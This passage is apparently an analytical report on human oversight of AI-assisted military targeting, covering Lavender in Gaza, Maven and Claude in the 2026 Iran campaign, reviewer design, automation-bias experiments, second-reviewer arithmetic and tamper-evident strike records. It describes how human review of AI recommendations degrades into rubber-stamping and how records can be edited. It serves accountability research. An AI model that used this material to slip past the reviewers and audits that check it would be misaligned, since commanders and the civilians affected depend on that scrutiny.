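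| Check | Deliberate strike | Dynamic strike |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting by intelligence agencies | If the commander requests it | Little chance, unless they vetted the target earlier |
| Validation | A board or similar body | Operations staff, during the strike process |
| Law, rules of engagement, no-strike list | Staff and the legal adviser, with the full folder | Still required, but with less time and often less information |
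| Collateral damage estimate | For each suitable weapon | Still required, done quickly |
| Approval | The joint force commander, or a delegate, approves a list | Whoever holds the delegated authority |

When time is short, the outside agencies and the board are the first to be left out of the review. If the aircraft that finds the truck can also attack it, the doctrine allows a "much abbreviated" process of coordination and approval, and one aircraft may carry out every step up to the attack. For the most urgent targets, commanders may accept a higher risk to civilians and delegate authority to the level with the best information. The Joint Chiefs advise making as many decisions as possible beforehand.

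An overseer who wants to influence such strikes therefore has to be present when the commander writes the criteria. If the criteria allow an attack on any truck of a certain length near a known launch site, the overseer can ask then how many farm trucks fit that description. It will probably be too late to ask once a farm truck appears on the screen.

AI tools can move more strikes into the faster, dynamic procedure because they find targets faster. Human Rights Watch cites Project ASGARD, a prototype targeting system that British forces tried in Estonia in 2025. Its backers said it cut the process from hours or days to minutes. The organisation argues that an army that creates its own time pressure cannot use it to excuse skipped precautions. The law does take operational constraints into account, and a launcher about to fire is a real one, but a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow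 creates no such urgency. Operators could be required to show that the urgency is real by recording, before they use the dynamic procedure, why the target cannot wait.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known dispute over how reviewers handle AI recommendations comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, published Yuval Abraham's article on a system called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. They said that early in the war, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

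The sources said the army adopted this routine and approved Lavender for wide use after intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that the system was right about 90% of the time. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 people on the list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700, though the army did not attack everyone on it. Confirming that a target is male would reveal an error if the phone had passed to a woman, but not if the system had marked a male policeman or a militant's brother because his calls resembled a militant's.

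The Israeli army rejected this account, saying in its 2024 statement that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and its information systems in general as tools for analysts. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own further restrictions.

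The army's and the officers' accounts conflict about what Lavender is. They conflict less about review than they seem to, because the army described its rule and the officers described their practice, which may have broken the rule. Logs of when each analyst opened and approved a file would largely settle whether analysts followed the rule, but the army has not published any. Even if they did follow it, their review is not independent as long as they belong to the organisation that produces the targets.

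Later evidence has strengthened some of the concerns but has not confirmed the 20-second review time. Human Rights Watch examined four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) quotes a Utrecht law professor as saying that about 90% of the identified targets were legitimate, but this seems to repeat the +972 figure rather than add a second measurement. The paper also cites a Guardian report of August 2025 that the army's own data implied that 83% of the dead were civilians. That figure includes strikes that didn't involve Lavender, so it cannot show how carefully anyone reviewed a name. The claim about review times still rests mainly on the six officers who spoke to Abraham. Their account is detailed, and the army did not answer it in its statement, but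 they saw only parts of a large organisation.

### Maven and the campaign against Iran

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the system now combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence on enemy forces, and offers commanders options for striking what it finds. For the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, it also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that Maven and Claude together proposed hundreds of targets during the preparations, with coordinates and ranked by importance.

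The campaign struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day and settled at 300 to 500 a day by the end of the third week, according to a CSIS estimate reported by Newsmax. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 after a month.

There is no public documentation of how officers reviewed those targets. Küsters and Conradie report that Maven sends its recommendations through the chain of command and that a person can formally approve or veto each one. They consider this control improbable in practice, but their evidence on Iran is largely press reporting. A Central Command spokesman told Bloomberg that the technology "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster", as quoted in NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026). Newsmax reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance. Without official figures, outsiders cannot tell how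 many of the 13,000 targets went to the intelligence agencies for vetting, how long a review took, or how often a reviewer refused approval.

A force that attacks 1,000 fixed sites on the first day of a planned campaign may have spent months studying them, so the speed of the strikes does not show how quickly it reviewed each target. The later weeks are more worrying, because the force uses up its prepared list and has to find new targets as fast as it strikes them. One source in the Washington Post report said that combining Maven with Claude had turned weeks of planning into near-real-time decisions. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

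In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after the United States first used Maven there. This comparison can't isolate the software's effect, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed, but it doesn't support the hope that AI would reduce civilian harm by itself.

Maven also analyses the results of strikes, according to Anews. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), written at the Pentagon's National Defense University, describes the general danger: when the data system behind a decision also supplies the evidence of its effects, commanders may infer success instead of observing it. A reviewer who judges a new recommendation by the software's past success rate could then be relying on the software for both the recommendation and the success rate.

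### The hearing of September 2026

In September 2026 five witnesses discussed these problems before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. The witness list in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* includes researchers and advocates but no Pentagon official, so no one from the department testified about how it reviews strikes. The commission included Abraham's Lavender article in its record.

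Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that an approval button alone does not show that a human is in control. She said the person pressing it often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation, and may be watching several systems at once. She wanted tests under realistic time pressure, including tests of whether an operator can interrupt the system. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that a compressed process makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised judgement.

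Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, focused more on how a system fails than on how autonomous it is. According to Military Times, he explained that a small change in input can greatly change a statistical system's output. Reviewers could therefore compare the software's labels across images. If it labels a building a rocket store in one image and a grain store in another taken an hour later, the reviewer has a good reason to hold the strike, even without knowing which label is correct.

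Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warned against blaming AI for everything. AI can also verify intelligence and detect changes in images, which might help a reviewer notice a new wall or playground. He also noted that commanders decide beforehand how much civilian harm they will accept. If that limit is high, a reviewer who only checks whether a strike stays within it will approve a great deal of harm while following the procedure correctly.

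The commission opened the hearing with the story of Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader in Iraq in 2004. He came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car, saw panic on one man's face and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. The story is a good argument for human judgement, but it doesn't do much to support remote oversight. No file would have contained the look Ellison saw, and a reviewer in the capital might well have approved the shot without it.

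### Designing the single review

Anyone who sets up a review of individual strikes has to decide what the overseer sees, when the overseer sees the machine's answer, what the overseer has to write down, and what happens after an objection.

An overseer who sees only the recommendation can check whether the form is complete and the target type is permitted. This is fast and limits access to secret sources, but the overseer cannot discover that the software is wrong about the building. With the raw video and intercepts, the overseer can find the flour, but the review takes longer and more people gain access to secrets. Even with full access, nobody can read the thousands of phone records behind a single score. A workable compromise is to require a few items in every file, such as the latest images, the date of each source and any evidence of civilian use, and to let the overseer open everything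 else without asking the operator. The operator should not choose which images count as the latest. Overseers also need training. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* stresses that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

Overseers can judge a proposed strike before or after they see the software's answer. If they record their own judgement first, the software cannot influence it, and their superiors can later count how often they disagreed with the software. The case for showing the answer first is that it saves time and may draw attention to a detail that a tired person would miss.

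When an AI proposes targets, its conclusion is hard to hide from the overseer, who knows that a warehouse has a file because the software flagged it. Removing the confidence score helps a little. It helps more to ask "What do people use this building for?" instead of "Is this a rocket store?", and to mix in files on ordinary buildings that the software did not flag. If 20 of every 100 files are of that kind, the overseer can no longer assume that every building is suspect. The extra files also take up a fifth of the overseer's time, which is a serious drawback during a campaign.

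Written reasons are meant partly to slow the overseer down, and they give a later investigator something to test. A reason should therefore be specific enough for another person to check, such as "Two launch tubes visible at the north door at 16:40; no people on the video between 15:00 and 17:00", rather than "Valid military target". Because busy people write stock phrases, the overseer should have to give three short answers, which are harder to copy than a paragraph of free text: what identifies the target, which civilians are nearby, and what evidence points the other way. These answers should be required for approvals as well as refusals, so that approving a strike doesn't take less paperwork than refusing it.

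**Objecting to a strike or stopping it.** Under US doctrine, the intelligence agencies can object to a target, but the commander can still attack it. This preserves unity of command and lets the commander act on dangers to troops that the agencies may not know about. However, a commander under pressure can ignore a correct objection without immediate consequences. A power to stop the strike solves that problem, but it lets someone who doesn't carry out the mission prevent it, perhaps because they misread one blurred image.

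For deliberate strikes, a hold that passes the decision to a common superior seems the best of the three. The United States already refers some targets upward because of expected collateral damage, and it could treat an overseer's objection in the same way. The rules must also cover cases where the superior does not answer. Letting the strike go ahead would give the superior's delay the same effect as an approval, but making it wait may mean losing a target that moves. A strike on a warehouse should wait. The commander on the spot should be able to strike a launcher without an answer only if he can show that it was about to fire, and he should explain the decision in writing afterwards.

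### Signs that review has become a formality

Even with all of these rules, a force can end up with overseers who approve any strike proposed to them. Some signs of this appear in ordinary records.

The simplest check is whether the overseers had enough time to review the files they cleared. Six overseers on a 12-hour shift have 4,320 minutes between them. If they clear 400 files, they have spent an average of less than 11 minutes on each, even if they took no breaks. If the average file contains 15 minutes of video, they did not watch all of it, even if they signed a statement that they had. Review times that barely vary are also suspicious, since a strike on a tank in a desert should take less time to review than one on a house in a town.

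A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of poor oversight, because the unit may be proposing good targets. It is more informative when compared with an estimate of the software's error rate. Suppose a separate check finds that about 10% of the software's recommendations are wrong, and overseers reject 10 out of 1,000. Even if every rejection is correct, they would have approved around 90 wrong targets.

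An inspector should also look for the following:

- Overseers approve files without opening the video or the source documents, which the access logs will show.
- The same sentence appears as the reason for dozens of different targets.
- The review has shrunk to one easy question, as +972's sources described with the check that a target was male.
- The number of proposed targets rises while requests for outside vetting stay flat or fall.
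- Operators label fixed buildings as urgent, which moves them into the faster procedure.
- Overseers have objected, but no objection has ever delayed or changed a strike.
- Approvals carry a time later than the order to attack.

Most of these warning signs can have an innocent explanation in a single case. A file may need no video, and an overseer may sign late because a network failed. Late approvals deserve attention first, because an overseer who signs after the order has not reviewed the strike as a proposal. Somebody in the unit also knew that the review was missing when the aircraft took off.

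## Whether a second human reviewer catches errors

Overseers who are honest and sign every file on time will still approve some wrong targets. A second reviewer helps only if she notices errors that the first one missed, and two people who read the same file under the same pressure may well miss the same errors.

### The arithmetic of two reviewers

Suppose software proposes 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong. One reviewer stops half of the wrong ones, so 5 get through. If a second reviewer also stops half, and her mistakes are independent of his, an average of 2.5 get through. People who ask for a second reviewer usually expect something like this.

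Now suppose the second reviewer can see the first one's verdict and repeats it 80% of the time. Of the 5 wrong targets that reach her in every 100 proposals, she judges only 1 for herself and stops it half the time. On average, 4.5 still get through, so she stops one extra wrong target for every 200 proposals.

Reviewers may also take less care because they know about each other. The first expects the second to catch any mistakes, and the second assumes the first has already checked carefully. Out of ten wrong targets, one attentive reviewer who stops half would let 5 through. If two reviewers each stop only 30% of the wrong targets they see, 7 get past the first and 4.9 get past both. If mutual reliance pushes both reviewers below about 29%, more wrong targets would get through than with the one attentive reviewer.

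Two careful reviewers can miss the same errors even if they never speak to each other. Suppose 5 of the 10 wrong targets are easy to spot, so that each reviewer stops 90% of them, and the other 5 are hard, so that each stops only 10%. Each reviewer still stops half of the wrong targets overall. But the first reviewer has already caught most of what the second could catch, so on average 4.1 wrong targets get through.

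Reviewers also refuse good targets. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of them and either can stop a strike, a single reviewer would approve 85.5 of the 90 good targets, and two reviewers would both approve 81.2.

| Arrangement | Wrong targets that get through (of 10) | Good targets that survive (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer who stops half | 5 | 85.5 |
| Two whose errors are unrelated | 2.5 | 81.2 |
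| Two, and the second repeats 80% of verdicts | 4.5 | 84.6 |
| Two who rely on each other and stop 30% each | 4.9 | 81.2 |
| Two who find the same targets hard | 4.1 | 81.2 |

Even in the second row, the extra reviewer rejects 4.3 valid targets while stopping 2.5 wrong ones. That trade-off is reasonable for fixed buildings, because a real rocket store can go back on the list the next day with better pictures. It is less reasonable for launchers, which may have fired by then.

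The rule for disagreements matters as much as the number of reviewers. If a strike stops only when both reviewers refuse it, 7.5 wrong targets get through, which is more than with one reviewer. Adding a third reviewer of the same quality to settle disagreements brings the figure back to 5. The force then loses fewer than 1 good target instead of 4.5, so this tie-breaker mainly protects the mission. To protect civilians as well, a superior who settles a dispute has to look at new evidence, such as footage from a fresh drone flight.

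### How readily people give up their own answer

These figures depend on how often a reviewer defers to someone else. The closest experiments tested one person with an adviser, not two reviewers working in sequence.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments presented to participants as drone warfare, one with 135 people and one online with 423. Participants saw a series of eight images, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

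The robot told participants beforehand that it could be wrong, but when it disagreed with them, they reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. In the first experiment, their accuracy fell from 72.1% before they heard the robot to 53.8% after it disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is below chance.

Participants recorded their answers before the robot gave its own, but most still changed them. Making reviewers write down their judgement first therefore preserves a record of what they thought, but it does not stop them from changing their minds. When the robot happened to agree, participants who kept their answer became about 16 percentage points more confident, although the agreement was random. A commander who sees two signatures on a file may feel similarly reassured, without good reason if the second reviewer copied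 the first.

The task was a memory test, though, and participants could not recheck the evidence, so taking advice may have been reasonable. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55%, and the less confident they were, the more readily they deferred. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures and that future studies should use people with relevant expertise.

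People deferred to advice less often when they could compare an image with a guide. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to look, and some of the features were partly or wholly hidden. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They changed it in 23% of the rounds with advice.

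The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. The study's proposed explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about the technology. If that is right, a half-day course could make people worse reviewers. But the differences are modest, the researchers did not assign anyone's background, and switching was sometimes correct.

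Participants deferred to people as well as machines. When the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, participants switched their answers most often if the adviser was human. A second reviewer who reads an experienced colleague's verdict before forming her own may therefore defer to it.

### Tests with cadets and soldiers

Military training may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Both groups did the same aircraft task. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%, but these appear to be percentages of all such rounds, including those with correct advice. For rounds with wrong advice only, the paper's statistical model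 gives about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

The cadets were also more likely to switch when told that their adviser had been tested extensively (8.5% of cases) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). The difference in testing had little effect on the civilians. These results suggest that reviewers should get the software's test results along with its recommendation.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. This finding is less reliable because they may have counted every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the advice matched the participant's own answer. The number of trials is about what that method would produce. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected correct advice. They also acknowledge that their measure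 cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

The comparison between cadets and civilians has other weaknesses. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice rounds compared with the civilians' 52%, although the statistical model adjusts for this.

A larger study in Israel found no automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a close replica of a military targeting tool. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the tool, especially if the expected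 collateral damage was high. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that the gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The result weakens the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. It does not show that they catch errors, because a reviewer who is wary of everything the tool sends will reject good targets along with bad ones. It may even be a reason to doubt that a second reviewer would catch errors, because she receives the file with a human colleague's approval on it, and the participants were less wary of human sources.

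Distrust of automated systems can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. Horowitz and Kahn recount that in 2003, by contrast, Patriot air defence crews tended to go along with the system's automated settings, and its errors in identifying aircraft contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

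Reviewers' own descriptions of how they use advice are also limited evidence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers in ethical military decisions, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. But people who defer to a machine may not notice they are doing so.

None of these experiments tests reviewers late in a night shift, after they have already read some 200 files. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes. Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, predict that under the volume and speed of a major war, reviewers will approve cases in bundles, defer to the AI or change its settings without permission. They add that few colleagues are free to help when everyone is overloaded, which is also when a commander would most want second reviewers.

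An army's orders can affect reviews more than the reviewers' psychology does. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army's procedures may require staff to trust software more than its accuracy justifies. They think the early reports of Lavender reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If an army decides that a 10% error rate is acceptable, a sceptical second reviewer who follows its rules will approve the same targets as the first.

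### How extra checks can lower safety

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The lead pilot had mistaken them for Iraqi helicopters. No AI was involved, and more than one check failed to catch the mistake. The fighters queried the helicopters electronically but did not get the replies that would have identified them as friendly. The crew of an AWACS radar plane had tracked the Black Hawks earlier that day but did not warn the fighters.

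The last check was the second fighter pilot, who was there to confirm the identification independently. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) explains that the second pilot could not get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. The first pilot had misidentified the helicopters and the second had not identified them at all, but each assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

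Carroll was replying to Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan argued that more guards could make the facilities less secure. He gave three reasons, all of which also apply to strike reviews.

Adding a second reviewer can lead to shirking, as in the earlier calculation where each reviewer stops only 30% of errors. It can also lead to overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. For example, an operator who knows that two people will check his files might start to send in doubtful ones, so that 20 of every 100 are wrong. Two reviewers who each independently catch half the errors would let 5 through, as many as a single reviewer did when the operator was more careful.

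Sagan's remaining reason is common-mode error, in which a single cause makes several safeguards fail at once. Adding a safeguard can also create a new way to fail. For instance, hiring more guards raises the chance that one of them would help thieves.

Strike reviewers are most likely to make the same error because they read the same file. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes how AI can determine which options reach a commander before he weighs them. AI can filter evidence in the same way. If the software selects three images of a warehouse and leaves out a fourth that shows families, a second reviewer who opens the same folder will see the same three images, and so will any reviewers added after that.

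Sagan showed only that redundancy can backfire. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simplified security system with growing numbers of guards and found support for two of the three mechanisms, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that the argument is coherent, but not how much real people shirk. In the example with 10 wrong targets, mutual reliance would have to cut each reviewer's success rate sharply, from 50% to below 29%, before two reviewers became worse than one. The more realistic danger is that a force adds a second reviewer, gains almost nothing and believes it has halved its errors.

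### The case for control in design

In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues that control belongs mainly in the design of a system rather than in late human intervention. He says designers and commanders should decide in advance how many missed threats to accept in order to avoid harming civilians. If they build a poor system, he argues, a person who reviews its decisions in real time cannot reliably make up for its flaws.

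Santoro gives the example of a white van that a weak intelligence report has linked to a threat. A soldier would look at how the van moves and what it is near. Santoro argues that if such cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle put them into a model, and if they are not, a tired soldier's hunch is no basis for killing anyone. He answers the objection that combat is too varied for a model to learn by arguing that a situation new to the model is probably new to the soldier too. He would still have operators watch for signs that the whole system was failing, but they would not override individual decisions.

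The arithmetic partly supports him. If better design and testing cut the wrong targets from 10 in 100 to 5, a single reviewer who stops half of them leaves 2.5. Two such reviewers whose errors are unrelated also leave 2.5 with the original software, but they refuse nearly 9 good targets, while the single reviewer refuses fewer than 5. If a force can afford only one improvement, it should often choose better software.

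Yet Santoro's argument is about an operator who is under extreme time pressure and knows no more than the system does. Someone reviewing a planned strike on a warehouse may have days, as well as video that the software never processed. She can also ask for another drone flight, which is a better way to handle uncertainty than relying on a hunch or a confidence score. Santoro's proposal for operators also depends on reviews of individual cases, because operators can't tell that a system is choosing the wrong vans unless someone establishes which vans were wrong. If they wait for a pattern to emerge, several strikes may already have gone wrong.

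Designers cannot anticipate every place where troops will use a system. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warns that a targeting model trained in one environment can give confident but wrong answers in another. It therefore wants a human fail-safe and asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could get waivers, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt.

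Five seconds is less than the survey participants had to recognise a single aircraft. It might be enough to abort an obvious mistake, but not to review a decision once, let alone twice. The group also accepts much of Santoro's argument, because it regards the brittleness of these models as a design problem and doubts that operators can consistently spot such failures in real time. Annett and Giordano want more human involvement than the group does. They consider passive monitoring insufficient and call for mandatory human checkpoints when a decision crosses set escalation thresholds, with logs that others can audit.

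Santoro is right about a gun defending a ship against missiles, and about most decisions made in seconds. His argument is much weaker for deliberate strikes, as long as the reviewer has information besides the system's output.

### When a second reviewer is worth having

A second reviewer is most useful if she catches the errors that the first tends to miss. In the earlier example of 5 easy and 5 hard wrong targets, she could work from different sources, such as intercepted calls and reports from people who know the town, instead of the same images. If she then stops 90% of the targets he finds hard and only 10% of those he finds easy, each reviewer alone still stops half of the wrong targets. Together, however, they let through only 0.9 on average, compared with 4.1 when they shared the same blind spots. A force should therefore choose a second reviewer who can see what the first cannot,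 even if she is no better at the job overall.

The second reviewer should record her verdict before she learns the first reviewer's. Nobody should then ask her to reconsider, because people often abandon a correct answer when someone disagrees with them. A disagreement between their verdicts should automatically pause the strike. If the reviewers talk it over before recording their verdicts, the more senior or more confident one may sway the other, and the log will show only that both agreed.

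Each reviewer also has to state what they identified and how. "I see two helicopters" was true, but it contributed to 26 deaths because it sounded like confirmation. A second reviewer who writes "concur" leaves the same ambiguity, so both reviewers should have to give specific written reasons. An answer of "I cannot tell" must count as a missing check and put the strike on hold.

Superiors can test whether a second reviewer catches errors the first one misses by planting wrong targets among the cases and counting how often both reviewers miss the same one. If each reviewer misses half of the planted targets and their errors are unrelated, both should miss the same target about 25% of the time. If that figure is 41% or 45%, the second reviewer is mostly repeating the first one's failures, whatever the cause.

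Finally, reviewers need enough time. The six overseers in the earlier example had 400 files to clear and less than 11 minutes for each. If every file needs two readings and nobody hires more staff, each reading gets less than five and a half minutes, and two reviewers may be so rushed that they do worse than one. Giving only 80 of the files a second reading would be better, because it leaves 9 minutes for each reading. The first reviewer should not pick those 80, because he would leave out the cases where he has missed something without knowing it. A fixed rule could pick some of them, such as files on buildings in towns, and a random draw could pick the rest.

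## Recording and investigating strikes afterwards

An investigator looking into a strike months later has to work out what people knew when they ordered it. Memories are poor evidence for that, and the software may have changed since. After two American missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, Palantir gave its Maven system new functions that re-check the intelligence behind a target, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). An investigator who tests Maven now may therefore be testing a better tool than the planners had.

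### What to store

An outsider needs at least the following to reconstruct an AI-assisted strike.

| Item | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether the unit used the version that reviewers had approved |
| Inputs, with the date of each | Whether the software worked from old or wrong material |
| The recommendation, with any score | What the software actually proposed |
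| What the human saw on screen | Whether a warning reached the reviewer or stayed in an unopened tab |
| Times of opening and approval | Whether the reviewer could have read the file |
| Written reasons | What the reviewer believed the target was |
| Damage assessment, including reports from outside the force | Whether that belief was right |

An investigator can use the stored version and inputs to run the software again. Some models respond differently to the same input, so the new answer may not match the original, and the unit has to save the original output as well. Joseph Chapa, the military ethicist who testified to Congress in September 2026, warned that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation, Military Times reports. Repeated runs can still expose an unreliable recommendation. If the software labels a warehouse a rocket store in only 60 of 100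 runs, the investigator can ask why nobody told the reviewer that the result was so uncertain.

Saved inputs are also incomplete, because they leave out any information that never reached the software. According to the Los Angeles Times, an analyst noticed changes at the Minab site as early as 2019 and logged them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database. An investigator who saw only Maven's inputs would never find that note, so investigators also need a copy of the force's other intelligence databases as they stood on the day of the strike.

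The damage assessment should carry the same case number as the recommendation. Otherwise nobody can calculate how often the software was wrong. Steven Feldstein asked at the same hearing to what extent the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress on civilian casualties does not have to state whether AI contributed to an incident. Amanda Klasing, another witness, proposed adding that information. The Pentagon could supply it reliably only if units had recorded it at the time.

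### How a hash exposes later changes

A unit that keeps its own records can also edit them. Cryptographic hashes make such editing detectable. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, which is 64 characters long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same code, but if someone changes an approval time from 02:16 to 02:46, the code changes completely. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code, or to work back from the code to the file.

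Suppose the major approves the warehouse strike at 02:16. The system bundles the record, computes its hash and immediately sends the hash to an inspection office in the capital, which adds its own time stamp. The record, with its secret video, stays with the task force. A year later an investigator asks for the record, computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the capital. If the two hashes differ, somebody has changed the record.

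The office that holds the hash has to be outside the unit's control. If the captain held both the record and its hash, he could edit the record and compute a new hash to match. If a record is very short, such as the single word "approved", someone who held its hash could guess the word and check the guess by hashing it. Adding a long random number to the record before hashing prevents this.

A hash cannot show that the unit failed to lodge a record. The system should therefore number the records in sequence, and an inspector should compare them with something the captain doesn't control, such as the supply office's count of missiles used. If the office counted forty missiles but the unit lodged only thirty-seven records, the difference would need explaining.

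### A treaty proposal from 2013

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed using hashes to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for such a ban. They proposed verifying after an attack that a person had ordered it, because a software change might make a remotely controlled drone autonomous and inspectors could hardly prove that no such software existed.

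Under this scheme, the operator's console would save the data shown to the operator, the commands received, and codes identifying the accountable operator and commander. It could also save video of the operator's hands on the controls. The state would keep this record. A "glass box", a device named for its public design, would store only the record's hash and the time of the command. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would periodically collect these hashes and check that the boxes worked.

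Another glass box on the weapon would record when it fired. Immediately after the command, the console would send this box the hash of the engagement record. If the weapon had fired before the command's time stamp, or its box held no such hash, the command from that console could not explain the shot. After a suspicious attack, the treaty organisation could ask the state for its engagement record and check it against the hash. Gubrud and Altmann argue in a shorter restatement, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, that the prospect of exposure should deter states from cheating.

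The scheme protects secrets well, since a thief who stole the organisation's whole database would get only meaningless codes. But an inquiry needs the contents of the record, and the state could refuse to produce them. Gubrud and Altmann expect the state to reveal selected details but do not explain how this would work. A file with blacked-out passages no longer matches its hash. One solution is to hash the video, the intercepts and the written reasons separately, so that a state can reveal the video alone and still prove that it is the original.

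A more serious limit is that an entry can be false from the start. If the captain saw civilians but types "no civilians seen" before the system seals the record, the hash will protect the false entry from later changes. Automatic capture helps, because a drone's video feed is harder to fake than a typed sentence. A sealed lie can also become evidence against the person who told it, since he cannot change it unnoticed once other footage turns up.

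Gubrud and Altmann want the commander to have enough information to tell fighters from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. But even an honest record from their glass boxes would verify only that someone gave a command. The attack on Minab might well have passed that test, because the likely error was in what people believed about the building.

### Opening an investigation and reading the result

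Records are of little use if nobody is obliged to look at them. In the US system, the command that carried out a strike often decides whether to investigate it and picks the investigator. The advantages are that the command has the logs, its officers understand them, and it can start at once. Soldiers may also speak more freely to someone looking for lessons than to a prosecutor. But if the command decides that a complaint is not credible, there is no investigation for anyone to criticise.

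Investigators are also less likely to find misconduct if nobody has asked them to look for it. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. According to WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*, the Army asked its investigators to establish the facts and circumstances, because an inquiry into wrongdoing would have required a different approach. They recommended no disciplinary action. An official said that the Army would have reconsidered if there had been evidence of malfeasance. A wounded officer, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, has complained to Congress and wants an outside investigation.

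The Army did not publish that report. CBS News, which obtained a copy, says in *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* that the nearly 400-page document is heavily redacted and that a general briefed at least three of the families in person. Publication matters more to relatives of civilians killed abroad, who usually can't get a three-hour meeting with a general as relatives of dead American soldiers can.

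### The US civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon had begun to build a more regular system. In August 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians after the military misidentified its target. A year later the department adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 11 objectives and 133 actions due by the end of September 2025. It covered both preparation before strikes and investigation afterwards. The plan created specialist posts in the military commands, a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train and advise them, a common database of incidents, and a steering committee of senior officials.

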